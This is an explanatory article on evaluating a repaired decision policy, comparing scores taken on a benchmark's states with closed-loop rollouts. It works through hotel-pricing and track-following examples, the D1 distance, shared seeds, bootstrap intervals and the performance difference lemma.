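# Evaluating a repaired policy on a benchmark's states and on its own

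## Policies, repairs and the states they visit

In machine learning and control theory, a policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Pricing software, self-driving cars and language models working through tasks step by step all follow policies. When a policy has a fault, engineers edit or retrain it, then test whether the new version is better. They can check what it would do in the situations a trusted policy encountered, or they can let it choose the actions itself and see what happens. These two tests sometimes rank the same repairs in opposite orders, partly because a policy that acts differently soon encounters different situations. A small example with hotel rooms shows this.

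### A hotel that sets one price a day

*Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) simulates a hotel selling 100 rooms for a single night. Bookings open 30 days ahead, and each day the hotel posts one of seven prices, from 100 to 220 dollars. On an ordinary day, about seven people look for a room. Each of them books this hotel, books a rival or gives up, and a lower price wins more bookings. The number of rooms left tomorrow is the number left today minus today's sales.

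The *state* on a given morning is the number of days left, the number of rooms left and the strength of the market. The *action* is the price. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into a price, or into probabilities over prices if the hotel randomises. A *rollout*, which many papers call an episode, is one run of the policy from the first day to the last, with each day's price affecting the number of rooms left the next day. The *outcome* is whatever the owner cares about at the end. Hotels usually track revenue per available room (RevPAR), which is total revenue divided by the number of rooms, sold or unsold.

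A policy can be a simple rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a system that a Chinese budget hotel chain piloted in Shanghai in 2015. Its state has two parts, the booking period and the revenue per room so far. Its action is an average discount of 10, 20 or 30 percent, so managers can read the whole policy as a table.

Suppose a smaller version of the hotel has 12 rooms to sell over four days, and demand is perfectly predictable. Two rooms sell on a day when the price is $160, and four sell when it is $120. Under a policy that charges $160 in every state, the four days start with 12, 10, 8 and 6 rooms left. If we change only the first day's price to $120, they start with 12, 8, 6 and 4. The two policies' tables differ in one entry, but the policies have no states in common after the first morning.

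Real demand is random, so a policy produces a spread of possible paths and not a single one. The *state distribution* describes that spread: it is how often each state occurs when a given policy is in charge. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it in two steps. Let $d_\pi^t$ be the distribution of states at step $t$ if the policy $\pi$ has chosen every action before then. Averaging over the $T$ steps of a rollout gives

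$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t .$$

The benchmark is the trusted policy. Its state distribution is $d_b$, and the repaired policy's is $d_r$. If the benchmark in the four-day hotel is the policy that always charges 160, then $d_b$ and $d_r$ each put a weight of one quarter on each of four states, and the opening morning is the only state they have in common.

The outcome depends directly on this distribution. *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (2024) gives a policy's performance as the sum, over all states and actions, of the probability that the policy reaches the state and takes the action, times the reward for doing so. A repair can therefore change the total by changing how the policy acts in a state or how often it reaches that state. In most systems of any complexity, nobody can write $d_r$ down in advance. As Ross and colleagues point out, when the dynamics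 are unknown, the only option is to sample it by running the policy.

### What counts as a repair

A repair is an edit or a round of retraining meant to correct a fault. The experiment that comes up most often below, from *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026), starts with a hotel policy that charges 120 dollars in every state. The policy is a table with 9,000 cells, indexed by time, rooms left and market. Several editing programs, one of them a language model, then try to improve it by shifting or resetting prices in rectangular blocks of cells.

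Other kinds of policy are repaired differently. *REDIRECT* (2026) retrains a robot policy around the point where an unwanted behaviour diverges from the wanted one, and is designed to limit drift elsewhere. *Kintsugi* (2026) changes named rules in a readable rule base, and a checking program accepts a change only if it improves the faulty behaviour and preserves the behaviour that already worked.

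It is not always clear what counts as a repair. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a language model rewrote some of the weights of a small neural network that had never managed to drive a simulated car up a hill. The edited network succeeded almost every time. The paper calls the result a grafted controller rather than a repair, because the new weights override what the network had learned and make it push the car in whatever direction the car is already moving. That distinction is fair when asking how much of the old policy survives, but it matters little for evaluation, because either way the new policy has its own state distribution.

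A small edit to a policy can also cause a large change in the states it visits. In *Local Edits, Global Ripples*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model agent that builds executable workflows under written instructions. They divided the instructions into seven segments, such as planning, tool use and validation, and edited only this part of the policy, keeping the model fixed. The state is roughly the work so far: the request, what the tools have returned, and the half-finished file. They found that editing the tool-use segment alone changed which resources the agent later settled on and how validation went. In their words, "edit locality does not imply effect locality". Changing one price in the four-day hotel has the same kind of effect, because there too every later step starts from a different state.

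### A benchmark that someone has approved

In most of machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning* (2022) notes that in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, "benchmark" and "dataset" are synonyms. A *benchmark policy*, by contrast, is a decision rule that people trust enough to compare other rules with. Because it acts, it has rollouts and a state distribution. In driving research, the benchmark policy is usually a human driver, known only through recordings of past trips.

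The benchmark need not be the best policy available. In the hotel simulator, it is a fixed rule with two parts. One part finds the price that maximizes today's expected revenue, given an assumed price at the rival hotel. The other raises the lowest acceptable price when bookings run ahead of a target curve. This price floor is the rule's only planning for later days. Zhu and Chang call such a rule "a reference discipline rather than an optimality certificate".

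They argue that a repair is worth measuring against a benchmark that might be beatable because operators often want more from a policy than revenue. Operators want to predict and explain it, and to know that it stays within the broad behaviour of a rule that someone has approved. The Shanghai pilot suggests that this is a practical concern. According to Rawat, the chain found that hotel managers would not act on a room allocation they could not explain. Revenue can also look healthy for the wrong reasons. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails*, argue that a pricing program can reach a plausible RevPAR by selling too aggressively or undercutting the hotel next door. Undercutting also moves guests from one hotel to the other, which changes the rival's stock and therefore its later prices.

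They concede that a repair that stays close to a biased or collusive benchmark will keep the bias or the collusion, so researchers need to choose a benchmark worth preserving before they measure distance from it. Distance from the benchmark is not a fault in itself. In the four-day hotel, the policy that always charges 160 dollars sells eight rooms for a total of 1,280 dollars, while the edited version sells ten for 1,440 because it departs from the benchmark on the first day.

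### Testing a policy in states it would not reach

A *reference-state* test looks up what the repaired policy would do in each state the benchmark visited. For the four-day hotel, this means reading four cells of the repaired table: day one with 12 rooms, day two with 10, day three with 8 and day four with 6. The repaired policy matches the benchmark in three of the four, but it never reaches those three states. The test leaves out the cells that will set the repaired policy's prices from the second day on, for 8, 6 and 4 rooms, so even absurd prices there would not change the score.

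The test is *counterfactual* in that it gives the repaired policy's action in a state that would have come about only if another policy had been acting until then. Zhu and Chang write $s \sim d_b$ to show that the states come from the benchmark's distribution.

In work on policy evaluation, "counterfactual" often has a stronger meaning. Rawat uses it for the question of what outcomes would follow if a new policy were deployed in place of the one that generated the data. Answering that requires knowing or estimating how the world would respond, such as how many guests would have booked at a price nobody offered them. A reference-state comparison of actions only requires querying the policy, which takes little compute and, for a table, is exact, but it doesn't show the consequences of those actions. The driving literature calls this kind of test open-loop evaluation, and *Post-Training in End-to-End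 Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it by the fact that the model's actions do not affect future states. Whatever the policy does in one state, the next state on the list is still the one the benchmark reached. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that scoring a robot against a fixed record of human behaviour assumes that the robot never leaves the recorded states and that the person's goals never change.

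Running the policy also leaves gaps, because rollouts cannot show whether a component works if the policy never visits the states it handles, as Zhu and Chang (2026) observe in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*. They divided a simulated policy into 24 components and ran it at three levels of demand. Only 55 of the 72 combinations of component and demand level had enough visits to support a score. A reference-state test can cover some of the components with too few visits, provided that the benchmark includes states they handle. This coverage is useful if conditions might later lead the repaired policy to those states.

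### Whose states, and what to score

An evaluator makes two separate choices that are easy to confuse. The first is whether to use the benchmark's states or the repaired policy's own. The second is whether to score, in those states, how closely the repaired policy resembles the benchmark or how good the results are. Either set of states can be used with either kind of score.

| | Similarity to the benchmark | Results |
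|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's states ($d_b$) | Hotel simulator: the prices that the repaired policy would set in states the benchmark visited, compared with the benchmark's prices there | Online shop: revenue per visitor on past days when the logged price was close to the one the new policy would have set |
| Repaired policy's own states ($d_r$) | Hotel simulator: the mix of prices in the repaired policy's own rollouts, compared with the mix in the benchmark's rollouts | Hotel simulator: RevPAR in the repaired policy's own rollouts |

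The top row is reference-state evaluation. The bottom row is *closed-loop* evaluation, in which the policy's actions affect which states it visits next.

The top right cell is probably the least familiar. In its example, Alibaba's shopping site Tmall trained software to set the prices of thousands of products. Rawat recounts that before any live pricing, the developers screened each candidate policy on held-out records from the specialists and rules that had previously priced the goods. They counted a recorded reward only if the recorded price was within a tolerance of the candidate's own. This scores results, since it measures money rather than resemblance, but the states are still those the old pricing system visited. More elaborate methods, which reweight the recorded actions to match the new policy's choices, can have the same limit. Rawat notes that one such correction at YouTube adjusts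 for which video the old system chose in a recorded state but not for how often the new policy would reach that state.

Similarity on a policy's own states, at the bottom left, can be measured in more than one way. The hotel example compares two overall mixes of prices, each from its own policy's rollouts. A finer, state-by-state comparison needs a benchmark, or a stand-in for it, that can be queried on the states the policy reaches. To train a pricing program, Zhu and Chang ran it, collected the states it produced, and had a teacher policy supply a price for each. They used these prices as training data, but an evaluator could also use them to score the program. This comparison is not possible when the benchmark is only a recording, because a recording cannot be queried on new states.

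Driving research shows why the columns need to stay separate even within one row. A planner may take a good path that differs from the human driver's, so *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports closed-loop measures that refer to the recorded drive separately from those that do not. Both kinds use the states that the planner itself reached.

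Most published comparisons move diagonally across the table, changing both the states (the row) and the measure (the column). *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests as one of states, the expert's distribution against the policy's own. The measure often changes too, since the open-loop score is often the distance from the human's path and the closed-loop score is often some measure of how well the drive went. If a repair does well on one test and badly on the other, the different states may be responsible, or the benchmark's way of acting may not have been the only good one. Separating these explanations requires a third score, from one of the two remaining cells.

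## How the two kinds of score are computed

An evaluator with a simulator can compute both kinds of score from one set of random seeds. A *seed* is a number that fixes the sequence of random numbers in a run, which determines, for example, how many guests look for a room on day 12. The test seeds should not have been used to make or choose the repair. In their repair experiment, Zhu and Chang produced and selected repairs on seeds from a pool numbered 100,000 to 119,999. They scored the final policies on seeds 200,000 to 204,999, which gave 5,000 held-out rollouts of 30 days each.

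### Scoring a repair in the benchmark's states

The reference-state test has five steps:

1. Run the benchmark on every held-out seed.
2. Store each state it visits and the price it charges there.
3. Look up the price that the repaired policy would charge in each stored state. Nobody executes this price.
4. Compare the two policies' prices, either state by state or within groups of similar states.
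5. Average the differences, weighting each state or group by how often the benchmark visits it.

The stored record has to include everything the repaired policy reads. For the hotel's price table, that means the day, the rooms left and the strength of the market. Another of Zhu and Chang's pricing programs also reads the rival hotel's last three prices, so testing it would require those too.

The lookup in the third step predates this line of work. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) runs one policy and checks at every step whether a second policy would have acted differently. Where the two disagree, the method follows each separately for a fixed number of steps, then resumes the first. The reference-state test omits these separate runs, so it detects that two prices differ but not what happens as a result.

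### Running the repair

For closed-loop evaluation, the evaluator runs the repaired policy on the same 5,000 seeds, executes its prices, and records the outcomes and the policy's behaviour, which is the list of prices it charged. For a hotel, the main outcome is RevPAR, but Zhu and Chang also report occupancy (the share of rooms sold) and the average price per room sold. RevPAR is the product of the two, so a policy that fills the hotel at low prices can have the same RevPAR as one that sells fewer rooms at higher prices. The evaluator can compare the policy's prices with the benchmark's by reusing the benchmark rollouts from the reference-state test.

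### D1 and its three versions

Both tests need a number for how far apart two mixes of prices are. Zhu and Chang use D1, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two histograms:

$$D_1(p,q)=\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)| .$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of decisions in which one policy takes action $a$, and $q(a)$ is the share for the other. D1 is 0 when the two policies choose prices in the same proportions and 2 when they have no price in common. Half of D1 is the share of decisions that would have to change for the proportions to match, so a D1 of 0.5 means that a quarter of the decisions would have to change.

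The same formula gives three different scores, depending on which decisions go into the histograms.

*Pooled D1* puts every decision from all of a policy's rollouts into one histogram. For both the repaired policy and the benchmark, the histogram comes from the policy's own states. The score is low if the two policies use each price about equally often overall.

*Episode D1* uses the same rollouts but averages the D1 values from a separate pair of histograms for each seed. Suppose quiet and busy booking periods are equally common, and the benchmark charges 120 dollars throughout quiet ones and 180 throughout busy ones. If the repaired policy does the reverse, pooled D1 is 0 and episode D1 is 2.

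*Reference-state D1* uses only the benchmark's states. Zhu and Chang divide these into 12 regions, made from two bands of time, two of rooms left and three of market strength. If $w_g$ is the share of the benchmark's decisions that fall in region $g$, and $P_g$ and $B_g$ are the repaired policy's and the benchmark's histograms there, the score is

$$\sum_g w_g\, D_1(P_g,B_g).$$

The four-day hotel shows how these calculations work. Its benchmark always charges 160 dollars and sells two rooms a day. Repair A charges 120 on the first day, which sells four rooms, and 160 in every other state. Repair B matches Repair A in every state the benchmark visits but charges 140 in all others, which sells three rooms a day while stock lasts.

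| Policy | Rooms left each morning | Revenue (dollars) | Reference-state D1 | Pooled D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 12, 10, 8, 6 | 1,280 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair A | 12, 8, 6, 4 | 1,440 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repair B | 12, 8, 5, 2 | 1,600 | 0.5 | 2 |

The reference-state test cannot distinguish the two repairs, because they differ only in states that the benchmark never reaches. Repair B never charges 160 in its own rollout, so pooled D1 places it as far from the benchmark as a policy can be, even though it earns the most. Pooled D1 is a closed-loop score, but it still measures resemblance to the benchmark.

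When all rollouts have the same length, episode D1 is never lower than pooled D1. In the pooled histogram, too many low prices in one rollout can cancel too few in another, whereas episode D1 adds up the two errors. It is therefore normal for a repair to have a higher episode D1 than pooled D1.

Episode D1 is also noisier, because each of its histograms holds only 30 prices. Estimating this distance directly from observed histograms typically gives an error of order $\sqrt{S/n}$, where $S$ is the number of possible actions and $n$ is the number of independent observations (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017, *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance*). With seven prices, that is about 0.5 for a single 30-day rollout and less than 0.01 for the 150,000 days in the full test. These figures are rough, because the formula leaves out a constant and successive days in a hotel are not independent.

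Averaging over thousands of rollouts does not remove all of this error, because absolute differences are never negative and so cannot cancel. Two sets of 30 prices drawn independently from the same realistic mix would be about 0.4 apart on average. Using the same seeds for both policies reduces the error, and a policy compared with itself on the same seeds scores exactly zero.

### A policy with one price

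For a policy that always charges the same price, the three versions of D1 are equal, and a short formula gives their value. Suppose the policy always charges 120 dollars and the benchmark charges 120 on a share $p$ of days. The constant policy's histogram has a 1 at 120 and a 0 everywhere else. The difference at 120 is $1-p$. The benchmark's shares of all the other prices also add up to $1-p$, and the constant policy never uses them. So

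$$D_1=(1-p)+(1-p)=2(1-p).$$

The constant policy charges 120 in every state, so it makes no difference whose states the evaluator uses. Pooled D1 is $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the benchmark's overall share of 120. Within rollout $e$, the distance is $2(1-p_e)$, where $p_e$ is the benchmark's share of 120 in that rollout. The rollouts have equal length, so the average of $p_e$ is $p$ and episode D1 is also $2(1-p)$. Within region $g$, the distance is $2(1-p_g)$. The average of $p_g$, weighted by the benchmark's visits to each region, is $p$, so the weighted distance is again $2(1-p)$.

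The starting policy in Zhu and Chang's experiment charges 120 everywhere, and it scores 1.153 on all three versions. The formula implies that the benchmark charges 120 on about 42 percent of days. That fits an earlier experiment, in which Zhu and Chang ran a similar rule at the rival hotel and it charged 120 on 42.58 percent of days. That share would give a D1 of 1.148.

The identity is useful for checking an evaluator's code, because different scores for a constant policy indicate a bug or rollouts of unequal length. The starting policy's three scores match by arithmetic, so the match is not evidence about its behaviour. Once a repair makes the policy's prices vary, the three scores can differ.

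Constant policies also show a weakness of D1, which doesn't depend on how far apart two prices are. If the benchmark always charges 120, a policy that always charges 140 and one that always charges 220 both have a D1 of 2. *Wasserstein distance*, also called earth mover's distance, is the smallest average change in price, in dollars, that would turn one mix into the other. It is 20 dollars for the first policy and 100 for the second.

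The two measures can rank policies differently. Compared with the rival's price mix in the earlier experiment, always charging 120 has a D1 of 1.15 and always charging 140 has a D1 of 1.55, because the rival charges 120 most often. The Wasserstein distances are 21.17 and 20.15 dollars, so 140 is slightly closer by that measure, because it is the median price and is nearer than 120 to many of the rival's higher prices. Zhu and Chang recomputed their repair results with Wasserstein distance and reached the same qualitative conclusions.

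### What grouping hides

Reference-state D1, as Zhu and Chang compute it, compares the mix of prices within each region, which can hide large differences between individual states. Suppose a region contains two states that the benchmark visits equally often. The benchmark charges 120 dollars in the first state and 180 in the second, and the repaired policy swaps the two prices. Both policies' histograms for the region put half the weight on 120 and half on 180, so regional D1 is 0. But the policies charge different prices in each state, so a state-by-state comparison gives a distance of 2 in both states and an average of 2, the highest possible score.

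If the first state has many rooms left and the second has few, the repaired policy overprices a half-empty hotel and sells its last rooms cheaply. An evaluator who saw only the regional score would conclude that the policy had copied the benchmark perfectly.

The state-by-state distance is

$$\sum_s d_b(s)\sum_a |\pi(a\mid s)-b(a\mid s)| ,$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ and $b(a\mid s)$ are the probabilities that the repaired policy and the benchmark take action $a$ in state $s$. If neither policy randomises, each state contributes either 0 or 2, and the total is simply twice the share of visits on which the two disagree. Merging states into regions can lower this number but never raise it, because differences of opposite sign cancel within a region. A high regional D1 is therefore solid evidence of disagreement in the benchmark's states, while a low one could mean either real agreement or a swap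 like the one above.

When the evaluator can query both policies exactly, the state-by-state comparison takes almost no extra work and seems worth reporting alongside the regional score. Grouping makes more sense when the recorded state omits information the benchmark uses. The benchmark may then charge different prices in what looks like the same state, so a single recorded price is a poor guide to what it usually charges there.

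Zhu and Chang ran into this problem when they trained a program to copy a rival hotel's prices without seeing how many rooms the rival had left. One version always charged the price it predicted as most likely. It matched the rival's price on 78.1 percent of days, and the L1 distance between the two hotels' overall price mixes, the same quantity as D1, was 0.032. Another version chose prices at random according to its predicted probabilities. It matched the rival on 69.5 percent of days, but the distance was 0.018. The first version charged the common prices too often, which raised its daily match rate but made its overall price mix less accurate.

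Small groups make the scores noisy again. When Zhu and Chang compared normal and deliberately faulty versions of a policy component by component, they scored a component only if both versions had a count of at least 12 in the same batch of data, for at least 14 of the 15 batches. If the counts could come from different batches, each version could have enough data in 14 batches and leave only 13 usable comparisons. Giving no score seems better than reporting a regional D1 that depends on a handful of visits.

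### Shared seeds and bootstrap intervals

Running both policies on the same seeds makes comparisons more precise. Some seeds produce busy markets and others produce quiet ones, so RevPAR varies a lot between rollouts under any policy. If both policies face the same markets, subtracting one result from the other removes much of that variation.

Let $Y_r(i)$ and $Y_b(i)$ be the repaired policy's and the benchmark's results on seed $i$. The paired estimate of the repair's effect is the average of $Y_r(i)-Y_b(i)$ over $n$ seeds, and its variance is

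$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_b^2-2\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_b\right),$$

where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of the two policies' results and $\rho$ is the correlation between them across seeds. With separate seeds for each policy, the last term is zero. Sharing seeds therefore helps when the correlation is positive, makes no difference when it is zero, and backfires when it is negative.

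Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the gain from pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing tax policies with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations for national output and wealth inequality ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For policies trained to balance the two goals, the estimated effect on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was −0.039, with a paired 95 percent interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which is too wide to show whether inequality fell.

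The gain from pairing was similar in the hotel experiment. Zhu and Chang estimated that a repair written by a language model had a RevPAR 0.276 dollars below the benchmark's, with a paired 95 percent interval from −0.692 to 0.146. The separate intervals for the two policies imply that independent seeds would have given a margin of about ±1.27 dollars, three times as wide. The correlation between the two policies' results on shared seeds must have been close to 0.9, and independent seeds would have needed about nine times as many rollouts for the same precision.

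Zhu and Chang calculated the paired interval with a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (2026) describes the procedure for comparing robot controllers over 200 or 400 matched runs. The evaluator randomly draws as many run numbers as there are runs, with replacement, so a run can be drawn more than once. The evaluator uses the same draw for both controllers, recomputes each one's score on the drawn runs, takes the difference, and repeats the process 4,000 times. The 95 percent interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these differences.

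This works for pooled D1 and reference-state D1 as well as for averages like RevPAR, because each repetition rebuilds the histograms. The evaluator should resample whole rollouts rather than single days, since the days within a rollout depend on each other.

The interval covers only the variation that the evaluator resampled. Resampling rollouts shows how much the result might change with different guests and markets, but not with another repair from the language model. Zhu and Chang had one main run of their language-model editor, so they could not measure that second kind of variation. In their study of policy components, they simulated 3,456,000 episodes but resampled the 20 components that had enough data, because their claim was about components. They warn that with so few components the interval may be too narrow. *Position* (2024) reports a similar problem in comparisons of learning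 algorithms, and concludes that bootstrap intervals are unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment.

Two policies that share a seed can still face different events. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain that an ordinary random number generator produces its numbers in a fixed order. Suppose a hotel simulator draws one extra number per booking to decide whether the guest later cancels. If a policy sells one more room than the benchmark on day 3, it uses one more number, and every later guest gets a number that the benchmark's run used for a different event. Each policy's average result is still correct, but the two runs are no longer properly matched, so pairing loses some of its benefit.

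Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "day 12, third guest, cancellation", so that the same event always gets the same number. An older and coarser remedy is to use a separate stream of numbers for each type of event. As a related precaution, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends seeding the environment separately from the agent. Then, if the repaired policy randomises its prices and the benchmark doesn't, the extra draws don't change the guests.

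### What each evaluation needs

| | Reference-state D1 | Closed-loop outcomes | Closed-loop D1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator or live trial | Not needed if records of the benchmark exist | Needed | Needed |
| Access to the benchmark | Its states and actions | None, unless the evaluator wants a comparison | Its actions, preferably on the same seeds |
| Work for each new repair | One lookup per stored state | A full set of rollouts | A full set of rollouts, which can be the same ones |

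Once the evaluator has stored the benchmark's 150,000 hotel states, running the reference-state test on another repair takes only 150,000 table lookups and no simulation. But rollouts are also fast in a simulator this simple. Zhu and Chang ran 3,456,000 episodes in about three hours on a single processor, or roughly 320 a second. At that rate, 5,000 rollouts of a new repair would take about 16 seconds, so there would be little reason to skip them.

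The balance changes when each rollout is slow, expensive or risky, as it can be with a physical robot or a car in traffic, or when no simulator exists. For example, a hotel with only past booking records can still work out what a repaired policy would have charged on each of those days, but not what it would have earned.

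## Why the two scores can disagree

A reference-state score measures how often a repaired policy would act differently from the benchmark, but not how much each difference would hurt performance. Some differences do no harm, and others ruin the rest of the rollout. A formula called the performance difference lemma gives exactly how much performance each difference loses. It also shows when a low number of differences is enough to guarantee a good outcome.

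### Three repairs of one policy

Suppose a vehicle follows a track for 50 steps. It starts on the track and earns one point for each step it begins there. On the track, it can choose *steady* or *brisk*, which keep it there, or *slip*, which puts it off at the next step. Off the track, it can choose *return*, which puts it back on at the next step, or *wait*, which leaves it off. The benchmark always chooses *steady* on the track, so it never leaves and scores 50. If something else pushed it off, it would return in one step.

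Three repairs, unrelated to the hotel repairs with the same letters, differ from this benchmark. Repair A slips 5 percent of the time and then stays off the track until the end. Repair B slips equally often but returns to the track immediately. Repair C never slips, but it always chooses brisk where the benchmark chooses steady.

| Policy | On the track | Off the track | Average return | D1 on the benchmark's states | D1 on its own states |
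|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Steady | Return | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair A | Slips 5% of the time | Wait | 18.5 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Repair B | Slips 5% of the time | Return | 47.7 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Repair C | Brisk | Return | 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Repair A is still on the track at step $t$ with probability $0.95^{t-1}$, so it spends an average of 18.5 of its 50 steps there. Repair B spends about 95 percent of its steps on the track. Both D1 columns compare the policies state by state. The last column requires the benchmark's actions in states that only the repair reaches.

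On the benchmark's states, Repair A gets a *false pass*, a good score for a policy that does badly when it runs. Repair C gets a *false alarm*, the worst possible score for a policy that does as well as the benchmark. Replacing D1 with another distance would not separate A from B, because the two repairs act identically in every state the benchmark visits.

Scoring each repair on its own states separates Repair A from Repair B but leaves Repair C at 2.0. Repair A's score was misleading because the evaluator used the benchmark's states, while the problem with Repair C's score is that it measures resemblance instead of results.

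### The value of an action

To measure how much a difference between two policies affects reward, an evaluator needs to know the value of each action. The *action value*, written $Q_t^\pi(s,a)$, is the average total reward from step $t$ to the end if the system is in state $s$, takes action $a$ now, and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. For a hotel, it might be the revenue still to come if the hotel charges 120 dollars today, with 40 rooms left, then returns to the policy's usual prices.

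The value of an action depends on which policy acts afterwards. Suppose the vehicle slips on the first step. If the benchmark drives from then on, the slip lowers the total by one point, from 50 to 49. If Repair A drives instead, the slip lowers the average total by 18.4 points, from 19.4 to 1.

### The performance difference lemma

Let $J(r)$ and $J(b)$ be the average returns of the repaired policy $r$ and the benchmark $b$ over $T$ steps. The lemma expresses the gap between them using the benchmark's states:

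$$J(r)-J(b)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_b^t}\Big[\sum_a \big(r(a\mid s)-b(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_t^{r}(s,a)\Big].$$

It also expresses the same gap using the repaired policy's own states:

$$J(r)-J(b)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_r^t}\Big[\sum_a \big(r(a\mid s)-b(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_t^{b}(s,a)\Big].$$

In both formulas, the inner sum weights the change in each action's probability by the action's value. The formula for the benchmark's states uses the repaired policy's action values, and the formula for the repaired policy's states uses the benchmark's.

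Researchers usually credit the lemma to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), although *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) also cites Ronald Howard's 1960 book on dynamic programming. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses both versions of the lemma to compare ways of training a policy to copy an expert.

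The proof is a series of handovers. Let the benchmark choose the first $k$ actions of a rollout and the repaired policy choose the rest, and call the average return $M_k$. Then $M_0$ is $J(r)$, $M_T$ is $J(b)$, and

$$J(r)-J(b)=(M_0-M_1)+(M_1-M_2)+\dots+(M_{T-1}-M_T).$$

The term $M_{t-1}-M_t$ compares two kinds of rollout that differ only in which policy acts at step $t$. In both, the benchmark acts before step $t$ and the repaired policy acts after it. The state at step $t$ comes from $d_b^t$ because the benchmark chose every earlier action. If the repaired policy acts at that step, the average return from there on is $\sum_a r(a\mid s)Q_t^r(s,a)$. If the benchmark acts, it is $\sum_a b(a\mid s)Q_t^r(s,a)$. Subtracting the second from the first and summing over the steps gives the formula for the benchmark's states. The same argument, with the repaired policy acting first and the benchmark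 acting afterward, gives the formula for the repaired policy's states.

An evaluator who knew $Q^r$ in the benchmark's states could calculate the repaired policy's return exactly. But $Q^r$ depends on everything the repaired policy would do after leaving the benchmark's path, so the evaluator has to run the repaired policy onward from the benchmark's states or estimate $Q^r$ from logged data that cover where the policy would go.

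D1 leaves these weights out. It adds up $|r(a\mid s)-b(a\mid s)|$, so a disastrous difference and a harmless one of the same size count equally. Because it uses the absolute value, an improvement also counts against the repair as much as a mistake of the same size. The two repairs in the four-day hotel had the same reference-state D1, but by the lemma, the first-day price cut is worth 160 dollars for one and 320 for the other, exactly their gains in revenue.

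Taking the missing weights from the benchmark's action values gives the wrong answer on the benchmark's states. By those values, each of Repair A's slips loses at most one point, so its total loss would be about 2.5 points.

### Two accounts of Repair A's loss

Repair A scores 18.5 and the benchmark scores 50, so both versions of the lemma should give −31.5.

The benchmark is on the track at every step. There, Repair A moves 5 percent of its probability from steady to slip. A slip at step $t$ costs whatever Repair A would otherwise have earned over the remaining $m=50-t$ steps, which is $20(1-0.95^m)$ points. That is 18.4 points on the first step, 14.5 halfway through and nothing on the last. The total is

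$$-0.05\sum_{m=0}^{49}20\,(1-0.95^m)=-31.5 .$$

On Repair A's own states, the calculation uses the benchmark's action values. A slip costs one point, because the benchmark would return straight away. Waiting off the track also costs one point each time, because it delays the benchmark's return by a step. (On the last step neither costs anything.) Repair A is on the track with probability $0.95^{t-1}$ and off it otherwise, so the gap is

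$$-\sum_{t=1}^{49}\Big[0.05\times0.95^{t-1}+\big(1-0.95^{t-1}\big)\Big]=-31.5 .$$

The slips account for 0.9 points of this and the waiting for 30.6.

The totals agree, but the loss is attributed to different decisions. On the benchmark's states, all of it is attributed to the slips, at an average of 12.6 points each, while on Repair A's states nearly all of it is attributed to the waiting. An engineer looking for something to fix would probably find the second breakdown more useful, because it identifies the rule for off-track states as the problem. Changing that rule from wait to return turns Repair A into Repair B and recovers 29 points.

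The same arithmetic explains the other two repairs. Like Repair A, Repair B would slip 2.5 times on average over the benchmark's 50 states, but it would lose only about 0.93 points per slip, for a total of 2.3. Repair C differs from the benchmark in all 50 states, but brisk and steady have the same value, so it loses no points.

### How small disagreements compound

An evaluator who knows D1 but not the action values can still ask how bad things could be. Suppose D1 is $\delta$ at every step on the benchmark's states. The repaired policy has then moved a share $\delta/2$ of its probability from some actions to others. Moving that share can cost at most $\delta/2$ times the difference in value between the best and worst actions. With one point available per step, and the current step's point already settled by the state, that difference is at most $T-t$ at step $t$. Adding up the steps gives

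$$|J(r)-J(b)|\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t)\;=\;\frac{\delta}{2}\cdot\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

For Repairs A and B, $\delta/2$ is 0.05 and the limit is 61 points. Every policy earns the first point, so no policy can lose more than 49, and the bound doesn't exclude any possible loss.

The bound becomes informative for this track once the policies disagree on less than 4 percent of steps. At 1 percent the bound is 12.3 points, which is close to the 10.5 points lost by a policy that slips that often and never returns. More importantly, the bound grows with the square of the number of steps. If the track is 100 steps long instead of 50, the same policy loses 36.6 points, or 3.5 times as many. A policy that slips 1 percent of the time but returns at once loses about 0.5 points over 50 steps and 1 point over 100.

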